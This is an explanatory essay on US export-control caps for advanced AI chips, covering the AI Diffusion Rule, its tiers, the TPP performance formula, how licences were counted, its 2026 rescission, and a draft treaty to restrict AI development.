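# Caps on the stock of advanced AI chips and controls on where they are installed

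## What chip caps are and where they stand now

An installed-base cap is a legal limit on the total amount of AI computing hardware that a country or company may hold. A location control limits where that hardware may be installed. Both belong to export control, the body of law a government uses to decide which goods may go to which foreign buyers. The main attempt to use them worldwide was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rule set chip limits for most countries. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but it is still the most detailed example of what such a cap would involve.

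### Why the number of chips matters

An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations governed by numbers called weights. To train one, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, scores its outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the next score. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training requires a huge amount of it. Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 perform many multiplications at once, and developers connect thousands of them in a cluster to work on a single model. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, states that producing the weights of an advanced model requires thousands of these chips and several months or more, and that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year.

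Running a trained model takes chips too, because every answer requires another pass through the weights. Anyone with more chips can serve more users at once or run more copies of an AI agent. Much of the hardware can both train and run models, so a limit on chips affects a hospital's chatbot as well as a frontier training run unless the regulator can tell them apart. Quantity is one crude way to do that, since a university lab does not need 50,000 chips.

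Before 2025, BIS believed that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in certain hands, chiefly those of Chinese military and intelligence services. That view supports a ban. The AI Diffusion Rule also addressed the risk that chips or finished models might reach China from large clusters in countries that were not adversaries. A ban would make little sense in countries such as Poland or Brazil, where many buyers are banks, universities and telecoms companies. A cap would allow ordinary purchases but stop a country or company from accumulating enough chips to train a frontier model. Chips are also easier to cap than models because they have to be physically shipped, whereas a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

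### Why American law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia is an American company, but factories in Taiwan make most of its advanced chips, so a chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over it under the foreign direct product rule. Roughly, a foreign-made chip falls under US export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is a direct product of that technology. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* breaks the test into steps: what American technology or software went in, what plant made the item, what the item is, and where it is going or who the exporter knows will receive it.

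The second route is the more powerful one. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* uses the example of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make the fast memory used alongside AI chips. Both make all their chips with American equipment, so the US government can restrict what they sell to China. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary on the first chip controls, states that every high-end chip has some connection to the United States. A US cap can therefore apply to a sale between two foreign companies, as long as nobody makes comparable chips without American tools.

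To restrict a chip, BIS needs authority over it and must also specify which destinations and buyers need permission. The AI Diffusion Rule expanded that authority by extending the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips from certain groups of countries to the whole world, and it required permission for sales worldwide.

### Licences, presumptions and parents

An export licence is government approval for a particular shipment to a particular buyer. US law requires one for some exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A licence exception lets any seller who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence.

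When a company applies for a licence, much depends on the presumption officials start from. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. CSIS points out that what newspapers call a ban on chip sales is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. BIS designed its country cap to work through the same licensing decisions. Officials would presume approval until the total licensed for a country reached its limit, and would refuse applications after that.

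Officials also need to know whose chips they are counting, and a buyer's address does not reliably show this. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. It therefore uses an ultimate-parent test, tracing the buyer's chain of ownership to the company at the top and checking where that company has its headquarters. A Singapore firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese for this purpose, so a sale to it needs a licence even if the chips never leave Singapore. Since November 2026, data centres in Brazil have generally needed a licence for advanced chips, but those with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

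The test depends on who owns the chips, so it leaves out anyone who rents computing capacity. BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It narrowed that position only in November 2026.

### Stock, flow and location

People often use "chip cap" loosely for three different limits. Suppose a company owns 800 chips, 80 of them in Country A, and wants to buy 200 more this year and install them all there.

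Under a cap of 900 on its stock, the company may buy 100 more chips and must then stop. If 50 of its old chips later burn out, it may replace them. Otherwise, it cannot buy more until the government raises the limit.

If the stock cap were replaced with a limit of 150 purchases a year, the company could buy 1,500 chips over ten years without breaking any rule. A yearly limit slows a buyer down, but it doesn't cap how many chips the buyer can eventually own.

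Finally, suppose the only limit is on location, and no more than 10% of the company's chips may be in Country A. The company may buy all 200 chips, which brings its total to 1,000. It may then keep 100 in Country A, which leaves room for only 20 of the new chips there, and the other 180 must go elsewhere. The number allowed in Country A rises as the company grows, so with 10,000 chips in total, it could keep 1,000 there.

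Only the stock cap directly limits how large a cluster a buyer can assemble. The share limit keeps most of a company's chips in places the government trusts while letting its foreign operations expand.

The AI Diffusion Rule contained all of these. The country allocation was a stock cap on everything BIS licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027, which the White House described as about 50,000 advanced chips per country. Chips would no longer count if their owners lost, damaged, moved away or resold them. A separate exception for small orders had a yearly limit of roughly 1,700 advanced chips per buyer. The largest cloud companies faced ceilings on the share of their computing power that they could install abroad. BIS expressed the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so more powerful chips would use up more of an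 allowance.

The allocation of 50,000 chips per country covered only some of the chips a country could import. Small orders did not count against it, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* told exporters that chips sold to companies with special approval did not count either. BIS planned to track the allocation by adding up the computing power on the licences it granted, not by counting machines in data centres. A country could therefore have reached its cap with several times that many chips installed.

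### The tiers and the approved companies

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 2 was most other countries, which had country allocations. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which still faced the existing presumption of denial for any quantity of chips.

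Two kinds of approval could exempt a company from the country allocation. A universal validated end user was a company headquartered in Tier 1 that could, with a single authorisation, build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3, within limits on the share it placed abroad. A national validated end user was a company from Tier 1 or Tier 2 approved to hold chips in one named country, up to a company limit that BIS would count separately from the country allocation.

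### From the China controls to November 2026

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send such chips to China and also covered the equipment for making them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule changed the technical thresholds, extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries and applied the ultimate-parent test to advanced chips worldwide. These rules were meant to keep chips away from particular countries, and none set a national quota.

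The AI Diffusion Rule capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, under the new administration, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement.

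Despite its title, the press release did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, legally in effect but unenforced. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the situation. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO's decision of 12 May, found that the planned rescission was not yet a final act, but that the blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

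The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older China controls, so once BIS stopped enforcing it, companies could reasonably wonder which of the older provisions still applied. BIS addressed one of these questions on 31 May 2026, issuing guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operated (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

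BIS formally rescinded the earlier rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This ended the country allocations and the worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts survived, a licence exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. BIS can therefore still claim authority over advanced chips made almost anywhere. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for five more countries and controls on remote access, but it set no new country caps.

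China now also faces a quantity limit, although the plan two years ago was to refuse it chips outright and ration Poland's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. This limits sales to China relative to US sales but does not cap China's stock.

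### What anyone can know about a cap that never ran

Nobody ever enforced the country caps, so any claim about their effect on investment, smuggling or AI development deserves suspicion. The evidence is indirect, and some of it consists of forecasts that compare a cap with the number of chips a country would otherwise have bought. Their accuracy depends on estimates of demand for AI chips, and that demand has been very hard to predict.

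More evidence comes from how companies and governments behaved between January and May 2025, when they had a compliance date to plan around. What they actually did counts for a lot, but they knew that the new president, who took office days after BIS published the rule, might well drop it. A muted reaction in those months would therefore not show that the caps were harmless.

The remaining evidence comes from similar controls, mainly those on China, which have been in force since 2022 and have produced a record of evasion and enforcement. These controls are much harsher than a cap. A buyer that is almost certain to be refused has a much stronger reason to smuggle or find another supplier than one with half of its allowance unused, so the China record may overstate how hard Tier 2 countries would have tried to get around their limits.

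## Deciding whether to limit total quantity

A government concerned about where AI chips end up has alternatives to a cap. It can review each sale, block sales to a list of named buyers, charge a fee on every chip, or allow unlimited sales to anyone who agrees to guard the chips properly. Most governments would combine several of these, as BIS did in the AI Diffusion Rule. But each requires officials to have different information, and each lets different shipments through.

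Suppose twelve companies in the same country each want to buy 4,000 advanced chips. Eleven are genuine, and the twelfth is a front for a Chinese military laboratory. The exporting government would also worry about having 48,000 chips in that country, no matter who owned them, because the country's rulers might one day take them over.

### What each method would catch

Under case-by-case licensing, officials read twelve applications and try to work out who each buyer is and what it plans to do. This gives them the best chance of spotting the front company. It also lets them bargain. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati company G42 got its Nvidia chips by divesting from Chinese firms, removing its Huawei technology and taking Microsoft as a partner. The negotiations lasted months, and repeating them for every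 country and every deal seemed far too slow.

Officials who judge license applications one at a time may also approve all eleven honest applications, since each is harmless by itself, without ever deciding whether the country should have 44,000 chips. They could keep a running total and start refusing applications at some point, but they would then be enforcing a cap they had not disclosed.

A ban on named buyers is much cheaper to run. Sellers check each buyer's name against a list, called the Entity List in the United States, and officials only have to keep the list current. But in the example, all twelve sales go ahead because nobody has heard of the front company. BIS tried to make such evasion harder in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies. It then suspended the change for a year and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026, according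 to Lowenstein Sandler's *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. Even with that extension, a list can only stop a buyer if officials already suspect the buyer or its owners.

Officials can set a fee without knowing anything about the buyers, but they have to guess how much a higher price would reduce purchases. If they guess wrong, more or fewer chips will be sold abroad than they intended. A fee also favors buyers with large budgets, so a 20% price increase may deter a university but not a military laboratory. A fee might still be sensible if each additional chip did about the same small amount of harm. But if the harm jumps once someone has enough chips for a frontier model, the government needs to be sure how many chips are sold, and under a fee the market determines that number.

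For Tier 1, BIS planned to attach security conditions to sales but not to cap them. A buyer would sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass its chips to outsiders without permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. BIS would ask to see the certificate only if the buyer was receiving about 16,000 H100-equivalents or more. The January 2026 rule on China has a volume limit and stricter conditions. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and applicants must list remote users connected to China and several other countries. Conditions like these work if someone checks that buyers keep their promises. But even if all twelve companies kept theirs, the country would still have 48,000 chips, and a company's promise offers little protection if its own government seizes the data centre.

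Now suppose the exporting government sets a cap of 40,000 chips. Officials need a reliable count and a number they can defend, but they don't need to know anyone's intentions. The first ten companies to apply get their chips, and the last two get none. If the front company applied early, it gets its chips, and the two companies left out might be a bank and a hospital group. A cap limits the total but doesn't distinguish between buyers, which is a strong reason not to use one alone.

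### Why supporters wanted a ceiling

The main argument for a cap is that individually harmless sales can add up to a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. BIS said it aimed to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters at any given time. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's reading of the rule, explains that BIS set limits for approved national companies to match clusters about twelve months behind those it expected frontier training to need. BIS wanted to let other countries' capacity grow, as long as it stayed behind the frontier.

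This argument overlooks that twelve rival companies with 4,000 chips each do not have a 48,000-chip cluster unless someone brings the chips together, whether by government order, through a series of takeovers or because one hidden buyer was behind several of the companies. A limit on the size of any single cluster would address the danger more directly, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, complained that BIS's controls applied regardless of cluster size. But to enforce such a limit, officials would need to know how buyers connected their chips after delivery. That is much harder to find out than how many chips officials had licensed, so the country total serves as a proxy they can measure.

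The proxy was also fairly loose. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a government gathered a full allocation of 50,000 in one place and ran them at 40% of that speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That is the amount of training at which BIS began to control a model's weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the same figure as the rule's definition of the frontier and describes the rule's objective as keeping Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind it. The allocation could not have guaranteed that gap when it took effect, but it would have had the more modest benefit of making it harder for a country to keep up as the leading developers moved to larger runs.

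CSIS says the caps also serve to leave "less surplus floating around" that might eventually reach China, and calls this an admission of the practical limits of enforcement. BIS can't watch every data centre, so it tries to ensure that the countries it doesn't watch have few chips beyond what their own companies can use, and it sends bigger buyers to approved operators that it can audit. This approach seems right for bulk diversion. If local companies are short of chips, they will also bid more for them, which makes reselling to China less tempting. But a smuggler can still easily divert 2,000 chips from a country allowed 50,000, and a cap doesn't help identify the smuggler.

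Supporters also wanted the largest clusters to stay in places where the United States or a close ally has legal authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as saying the rule would ensure this. The worry is that companies choose sites for commercial reasons such as cheap power, easy construction and government incentives, and CSIS points out that those places may not be reliably aligned with Washington. Contracts and security audits help while relations are good, but in a crisis it matters a great deal which country's police can enter the building.

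Finally, a ceiling gives a government something to trade. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, explains the whole rule as an attempt to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how BIS restricts sales everywhere, then lifts the restriction for data centre operators who agree to track and report their chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could also double its country's allocation by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. This is roughly the G42 bargain, but with the terms published in advance so that buyers don't have to spend months finding out what they are.

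However, using the cap as leverage is hard to reconcile with using it to limit accumulation. If 50,000 chips is about as many as a country can safely have, a signed agreement on export controls and clean energy is an odd reason to allow 100,000. If the number is mainly a starting point for negotiation, BIS can be generous, but it shouldn't then claim that the number itself keeps anyone safe. The rule's supporters could answer that a country with good export controls is less dangerous at any quantity. That is plausible when the concern is diversion, but much less so when the concern is a government that wants its own frontier model.

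### The objections, with the replies

Critics first objected that caps would reduce American companies' sales. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that foreign sales pay for domestic investment, which leads to more sales by producing faster chips and attracting talented people. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that the country whose technology has the most users and the most software built around it will win. It gives the example of Nvidia, where researchers and developers prefer the company's CUDA software, which ties them to its chips.

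The best reply to the argument about lost revenue is that chips have been scarce. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. If Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, it can sell a chip barred from Jakarta to a buyer in Texas and lose very little. This doesn't answer the argument about habit, since developers in Jakarta who can't get Nvidia's chips will still learn on others. The reply would also fail if supply caught up with demand, which could happen while the caps were in force, since BIS meant them to last for years.

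Brookings also objects that these chips have many uses besides AI. People use them to analyse large data sets, generate graphics and solve optimisation problems, so a shortage would hold back a country's computing generally. The White House replied that the overwhelming majority of orders fell under the small-order exception. That is a reasonable answer, because few customers need 10,000 chips for purposes unrelated to AI.

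The complaint about competition is harder to dismiss. Brookings calls the companies with universal approval a cartel and expects them to lobby for rules that preserve their position. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns of a global oligopoly and says that a single large cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation. The claim about allocations is overstated, because only a company without special approval would have drawn on them. But this strengthens the concern about oligopoly, since local firms would have shared 50,000 chips while approved American companies built in the same country under separate and much larger limits.

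CSIS expects much the same result as Brookings. Data centre owners in Tier 2 countries have loans to repay and cannot leave racks empty while they wait for approval, so they would probably lease the space to large American cloud companies. CSIS presents this as part of how the policy would succeed, since customers who build on American clouds find it expensive to leave. The two disagree about whether the United States should want this outcome.

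Caps can also offend partner countries, which the Trump administration gave as one of its reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Brookings counted about 150 countries in the rule's middle tier. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the rule would have had a limited effect on most of them, because few have both the ambition and the ability to build major AI data centres. CSIS thinks they would still resent it, because telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is different from telling it that it was never going to win. It expects resentful governments to look for ways to depend less on Washington, perhaps by working together on a modest chip of their own.

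CSIS argues persuasively that the cap was insulting, but some countries would have gained. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, so a small-order exception and an allocation with a presumption of approval were improvements for them. A cap adds a new restriction only for countries that could previously buy freely.

Whether the rule makes paperwork better or worse also depends largely on what a company had to do before. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic." The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the extra monitoring and record-keeping and doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system while the government was cutting jobs. CSIS counted 19 certification and policy requirements for a company seeking universal approval, from staff vetting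 to the disposal of old chips. This is plainly worse for a company that used to ship to Poland without a licence, but one that had been applying for a licence for each shipment to the Gulf might welcome a single approval covering many shipments. CSIS suggests that BIS could use the staff time it saved on licensing for enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment thinks much of the concept is sound but warns that the rule would need competent administration to avoid long delays.

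Companies objected most strongly that caps would hand the market to Chinese suppliers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Nvidia and Oracle lobbied intensely against the rule, and industry critics argued that Tier 2 countries would turn to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Biden officials replied that China could not export many advanced chips while its own companies were short of them. Their claim was about January 2025, and whether it holds later depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. CSIS accepted the officials' view for the short term, but thought the policy would last only while China progressed more slowly than Washington expected and switching suppliers cost more than complying. A cap that makes sense one year can therefore become self-defeating a few years later.

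The Carnegie Endowment warned in January 2025 that if the new administration scrapped the rule, it would still have to deal with smuggling, remote access and countries with ties to both Washington and Beijing. CSIS thought it more likely than not that President Trump would keep the rule and expand it. That forecast was wrong, but the Carnegie Endowment's warning was largely right. BIS cited diversion risks for the five countries it added in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster), and its new controls on remote access apply to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The administration had gone back to licensing, aimed at a handful of places. Licensing offends fewer countries than the caps did, five instead of well over a hundred, and exporters to most of the world have less to file. Unlike the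 caps, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many chips a country such as Malaysia should have in total.

### A cap meant to halt AI development

All of these arguments assume that the United States and its allies should keep building more powerful AI and that the problem is who else can build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers stop, does not share these assumptions. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that restricted AI development everywhere, including in their own laboratories.

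The draft would require member countries to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and gather them in sites that inspectors could monitor. Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they could train only if they declared the run and accepted monitoring. The draft would limit how much computing power anyone could hold without supervision, but a great deal of hardware would keep running under supervision because people could go on using existing AI systems.

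These thresholds are very low. BIS would have let a single buyer import a hundred times as many chips each year without a licence. The training limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations that CSIS associates with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model on that scale. The thresholds fit together sensibly. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about eighteen days to perform 10²² operations, but around five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who kept just under the hardware limit could train small models unobserved but would take years to break the ban. With 160 hidden chips it would take six months, so the treaty depends heavily on finding chips that people have already bought.

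The most obvious objection is that no major government wants this, and the institute's team concedes that the political will does not yet exist. There is also a technical problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A limit of 10²⁴ operations might hold back dangerous models today but fail to do so in a few years, even if everyone obeyed it. The draft would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That addresses the problem but places a heavy burden on governments, which would have to police what scientists work on as well as what hardware they own, and ideas are far easier to hide than data centres.

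Critics can also reasonably ask who would control the monitored sites. Gathering most of the world's AI chips into a known set of buildings makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for the host government to seize if the agreement collapses. The institute would presumably reply that the chips are already in buildings someone controls, mostly without monitoring, and that a visible seizure is better than a secret project.

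An agreement that included China would remove one of the main objections to the American caps, because Chinese suppliers could not profit from restrictions that also bound China. The danger would then come from any country outside the agreement that could make or obtain chips. The United States would also have to accept limits and foreign inspection in its own data centres, which no version of the AI Diffusion Rule required.

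## Counting chips and setting the limit

BIS set its caps in TPP because a cap on the number of chips would have given every buyer a reason to order only the newest. It took the TPP formula from its 2023 controls on China, where officials used it to decide whether a particular chip was too powerful to sell. Adding up chips' TPP scores to measure a whole country's computing power was a new use, and the formula's gaps matter more for that purpose.

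### How the formula works

BIS's first attempt, in October 2022, multiplied a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. It did not define an operation, and a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS conceded the point a year later and replaced the measure with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

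MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of these computations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs to the multiplication, and if the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts.

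Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since AI chips can usually do about twice as many calculations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830. At 16 bits, it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

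BIS's technical notes define a chip's speed as its theoretical maximum. Officials assume this is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its brochures, and don't test the chip themselves. The exception is the speed for "sparse" matrices, in which so many entries are zero that the chip can skip half the work. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for these, but BIS uses the lower figure for ordinary dense matrices.

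If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of them. This can penalise a buyer for a feature it doesn't use. If a designer triples a chip's speed on 4-bit numbers and changes nothing else, the chip's TPP may go up. Each chip then uses up more of the buyer's allowance, even though a lab that trains its models at 16 bits gets no benefit.

Only chips above a certain performance level count. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. If this were the only threshold, a designer could cut an H100 into four chips scoring about 3,960 each and sell them freely. BIS therefore also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have a high enough performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A quarter of an H100 has the same density as a whole one, about 19, which is far above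 the cutoff of 5.92. A tenth of an H100 would score 1,583, just below the lower threshold, but training a large model on such small chips would require connecting ten times as many of them.

### From TPP to chips

The country allocation was 790 million TPP, enough for about 49,900 H100s, which the White House rounded to 50,000. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. The same allocation therefore covers roughly 22,000 B200s.

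TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a CSIS warning that the caps may effectively shrink as hardware improves. The number of chips allowed falls, but their total processing power does not. By BIS's measure, 22,000 B200s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, and they need less floor space and electricity. A country that waited for the newer chip would lose only the time it spent waiting. The allowance does shrink relative to what uncapped buyers own, because those buyers can acquire the better chips in growing numbers.

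### What the formula leaves out

In 2024, Nvidia released the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but more and faster memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and can read 4.8 terabytes a second.

This makes a large difference to anyone running a model. A chatbot produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read the whole model about 48 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, which limits how fast each can answer, however quickly it multiplies. The H100 also has only 10 gigabytes left for keeping track of users' conversations, while the H200 has 71. Operators can partly get around the speed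 limit by answering many users on each pass through the weights, but that takes spare memory, which again favours the H200. Memory matters less in training, where the chip does more arithmetic on the data it reads.

A country that filled its allocation with H200s would therefore have over 40% more total memory speed than one that chose H100s, but BIS would count the two as equal. It would also have about 36% more than a country that chose B200s. Each B200 is faster, at about 8 terabytes a second, but far fewer fit within the allocation. Under a TPP cap, a cloud company that mainly runs finished models might sensibly order H200s instead of the newer B200s.

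That would be odd for a regulator to encourage, because the older chip uses scarce factory capacity less efficiently. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that for each H200 exported, suppliers could instead have made B200s with a total of 1.7 times its processing performance.

BIS never included memory in the calculation it used for country caps, though it knew that memory mattered. In December 2024, it put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside AI chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, when a seller notified officials of certain less powerful chips bound for China, they were to check whether the memory speed exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. BIS also used both memory speed and TPP in its January 2026 rule on China.

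There is a case for leaving memory bandwidth out of the formula. A cap needs a single number, so including bandwidth means deciding how many gigabytes a second are worth one unit of TPP. The right exchange rate depends on whether the owner is training models or running them, and on how developers design the next generation of models. TPP is the better single measure if the purpose is to stop countries assembling frontier training clusters, but it is a much weaker measure of how many AI agents a country could run at once.

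The total also leaves out how the chips are connected. Ten thousand H100s in one hall, linked by fast cables, can work on a single model. The same number spread across a thousand offices would add the same amount to the total but be nearly useless for that purpose.

### A running total of licences

BIS called the country allocation a limit on the installed base but planned to track it by adding up licences. The total accumulates from 2025 and excludes chips exported earlier, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation's text.

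The rule's published introduction differs from this text in two places. There, BIS wrote of totalling the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year". The text rules out that reading, under which a country might have received another 790 million TPP every January, enough for about 150,000 H100s in total by the end of 2027.

The other difference concerns chips that their owners lost, damaged, moved or resold. According to the introduction, these would stop counting against the country. The text provides for this in the company limits on national validated end users, but not in the country allocation. Where the two conflict, the text has the better claim to be the law. BIS could still have chosen to subtract failed chips, but it would have needed a way to find out about them, and ordinary licence holders did not have to submit regular inventories.

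Read literally, the text could also have led BIS to count the same chip twice. Suppose a Chilean company buys 1,000 licensed chips and later sells them to a company in Peru under a second licence. Peru's total goes up by 1,000, but the text doesn't provide for subtracting those chips from Chile's. Even a sale between two Chilean companies could add to Chile's total, because the licence requirement covered transfers within a country. BIS would probably have corrected such an obvious error, but exporters would have had to ask whether it had.

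Licensed chips may also never be delivered. To discourage companies from reserving chips they had no firm plan to buy, BIS required a purchase order with each application and would generally license only the quantity ordered. The order could still be conditional on BIS's approval, and most licences would last one year. The regulation left unclear whether the TPP would be returned to the country's allocation if the sale fell through.

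So the official total could have been too high or too low. Suppose a country had 20,000 H100s before 2025 and receives licences for another 50,000. BIS's tally is 50,000, which puts the country at its cap, but its data centres hold 70,000. If 5,000 of those chips burn out, the tally stays at 50,000. It may also stay there if a buyer goes bankrupt before taking delivery of another 5,000.

Counting licences was easier than taking a census of chips because BIS already had all the licences. It could publish a figure for every country without sending anyone abroad, and it set up a public dashboard, dated 15 January 2025, to do so. A census would have required every owner in well over a hundred countries to report its chips, and someone to check the reports. Because the cap was going to last three years and most of the chips in question were still unsold, a running total of licensed chips was a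 reasonable substitute. It would have become a worse substitute every year, as more of those chips wore out or changed hands.

### Chips outside the count

The exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, enough for about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer and get a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance. They also had to send BIS a copy of the statement within 30 days and notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

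The allowance reset every January, and BIS set no limit on how many companies in a country could use it. Ten companies that took the maximum from 2025 to 2027 would have acquired 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country allocation, none of which would have counted toward the official total. With the 70,000 chips in the earlier example, the country would have had 121,000 under a nominal cap of 50,000. A rich country with many large firms could have acquired many more.

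BIS justified the exception by saying that 1,700 chips are far too few to train a frontier model, which is true of each order alone. But the case for a country cap was that harmless purchases can add up, and BIS dropped that reasoning for small orders. A combined ceiling on small orders would have been more consistent, though it would have made a hospital's order for 50 chips depend on how many chips others had already ordered that year, and officials would have had to track thousands of minor sales. BIS seems to have accepted an incomplete count to avoid that paperwork.

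The count also excluded chips passing through factories. An AI chip made in Taiwan may go to a second country for packaging and testing and to a third for assembly into a server before it reaches a customer. If BIS had counted the chip at each stop, a country with a large electronics industry would have used up its allocation on chips that left a few weeks later. A separate exception therefore covered private companies that were developing, producing or storing the chips. These companies could not use the chips to train AI models, and they had to record how many entered and left each facility, updating the records at least every six months. Companies controlled by a foreign government did not qualify.

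This part of the rule is closer to a census than the country total is, because someone has to compare the number of chips that arrive with the number that leave. It also stayed in force after the rescission, which makes sense because a government that requires licences for some destinations still has to let chips pass through factories on the way, even without caps.

Finally, sellers could ship many chips to Tier 2 countries without a licence if the manufacturer had neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. These included gaming cards, some of which score above 4,800. BIS counted only the chips it licensed, so chips shipped this way would not have appeared in any country's total. A few thousand gaming cards make a poor training cluster because they lack the fast connections of data-centre chips, but they can run small and medium-sized models well.

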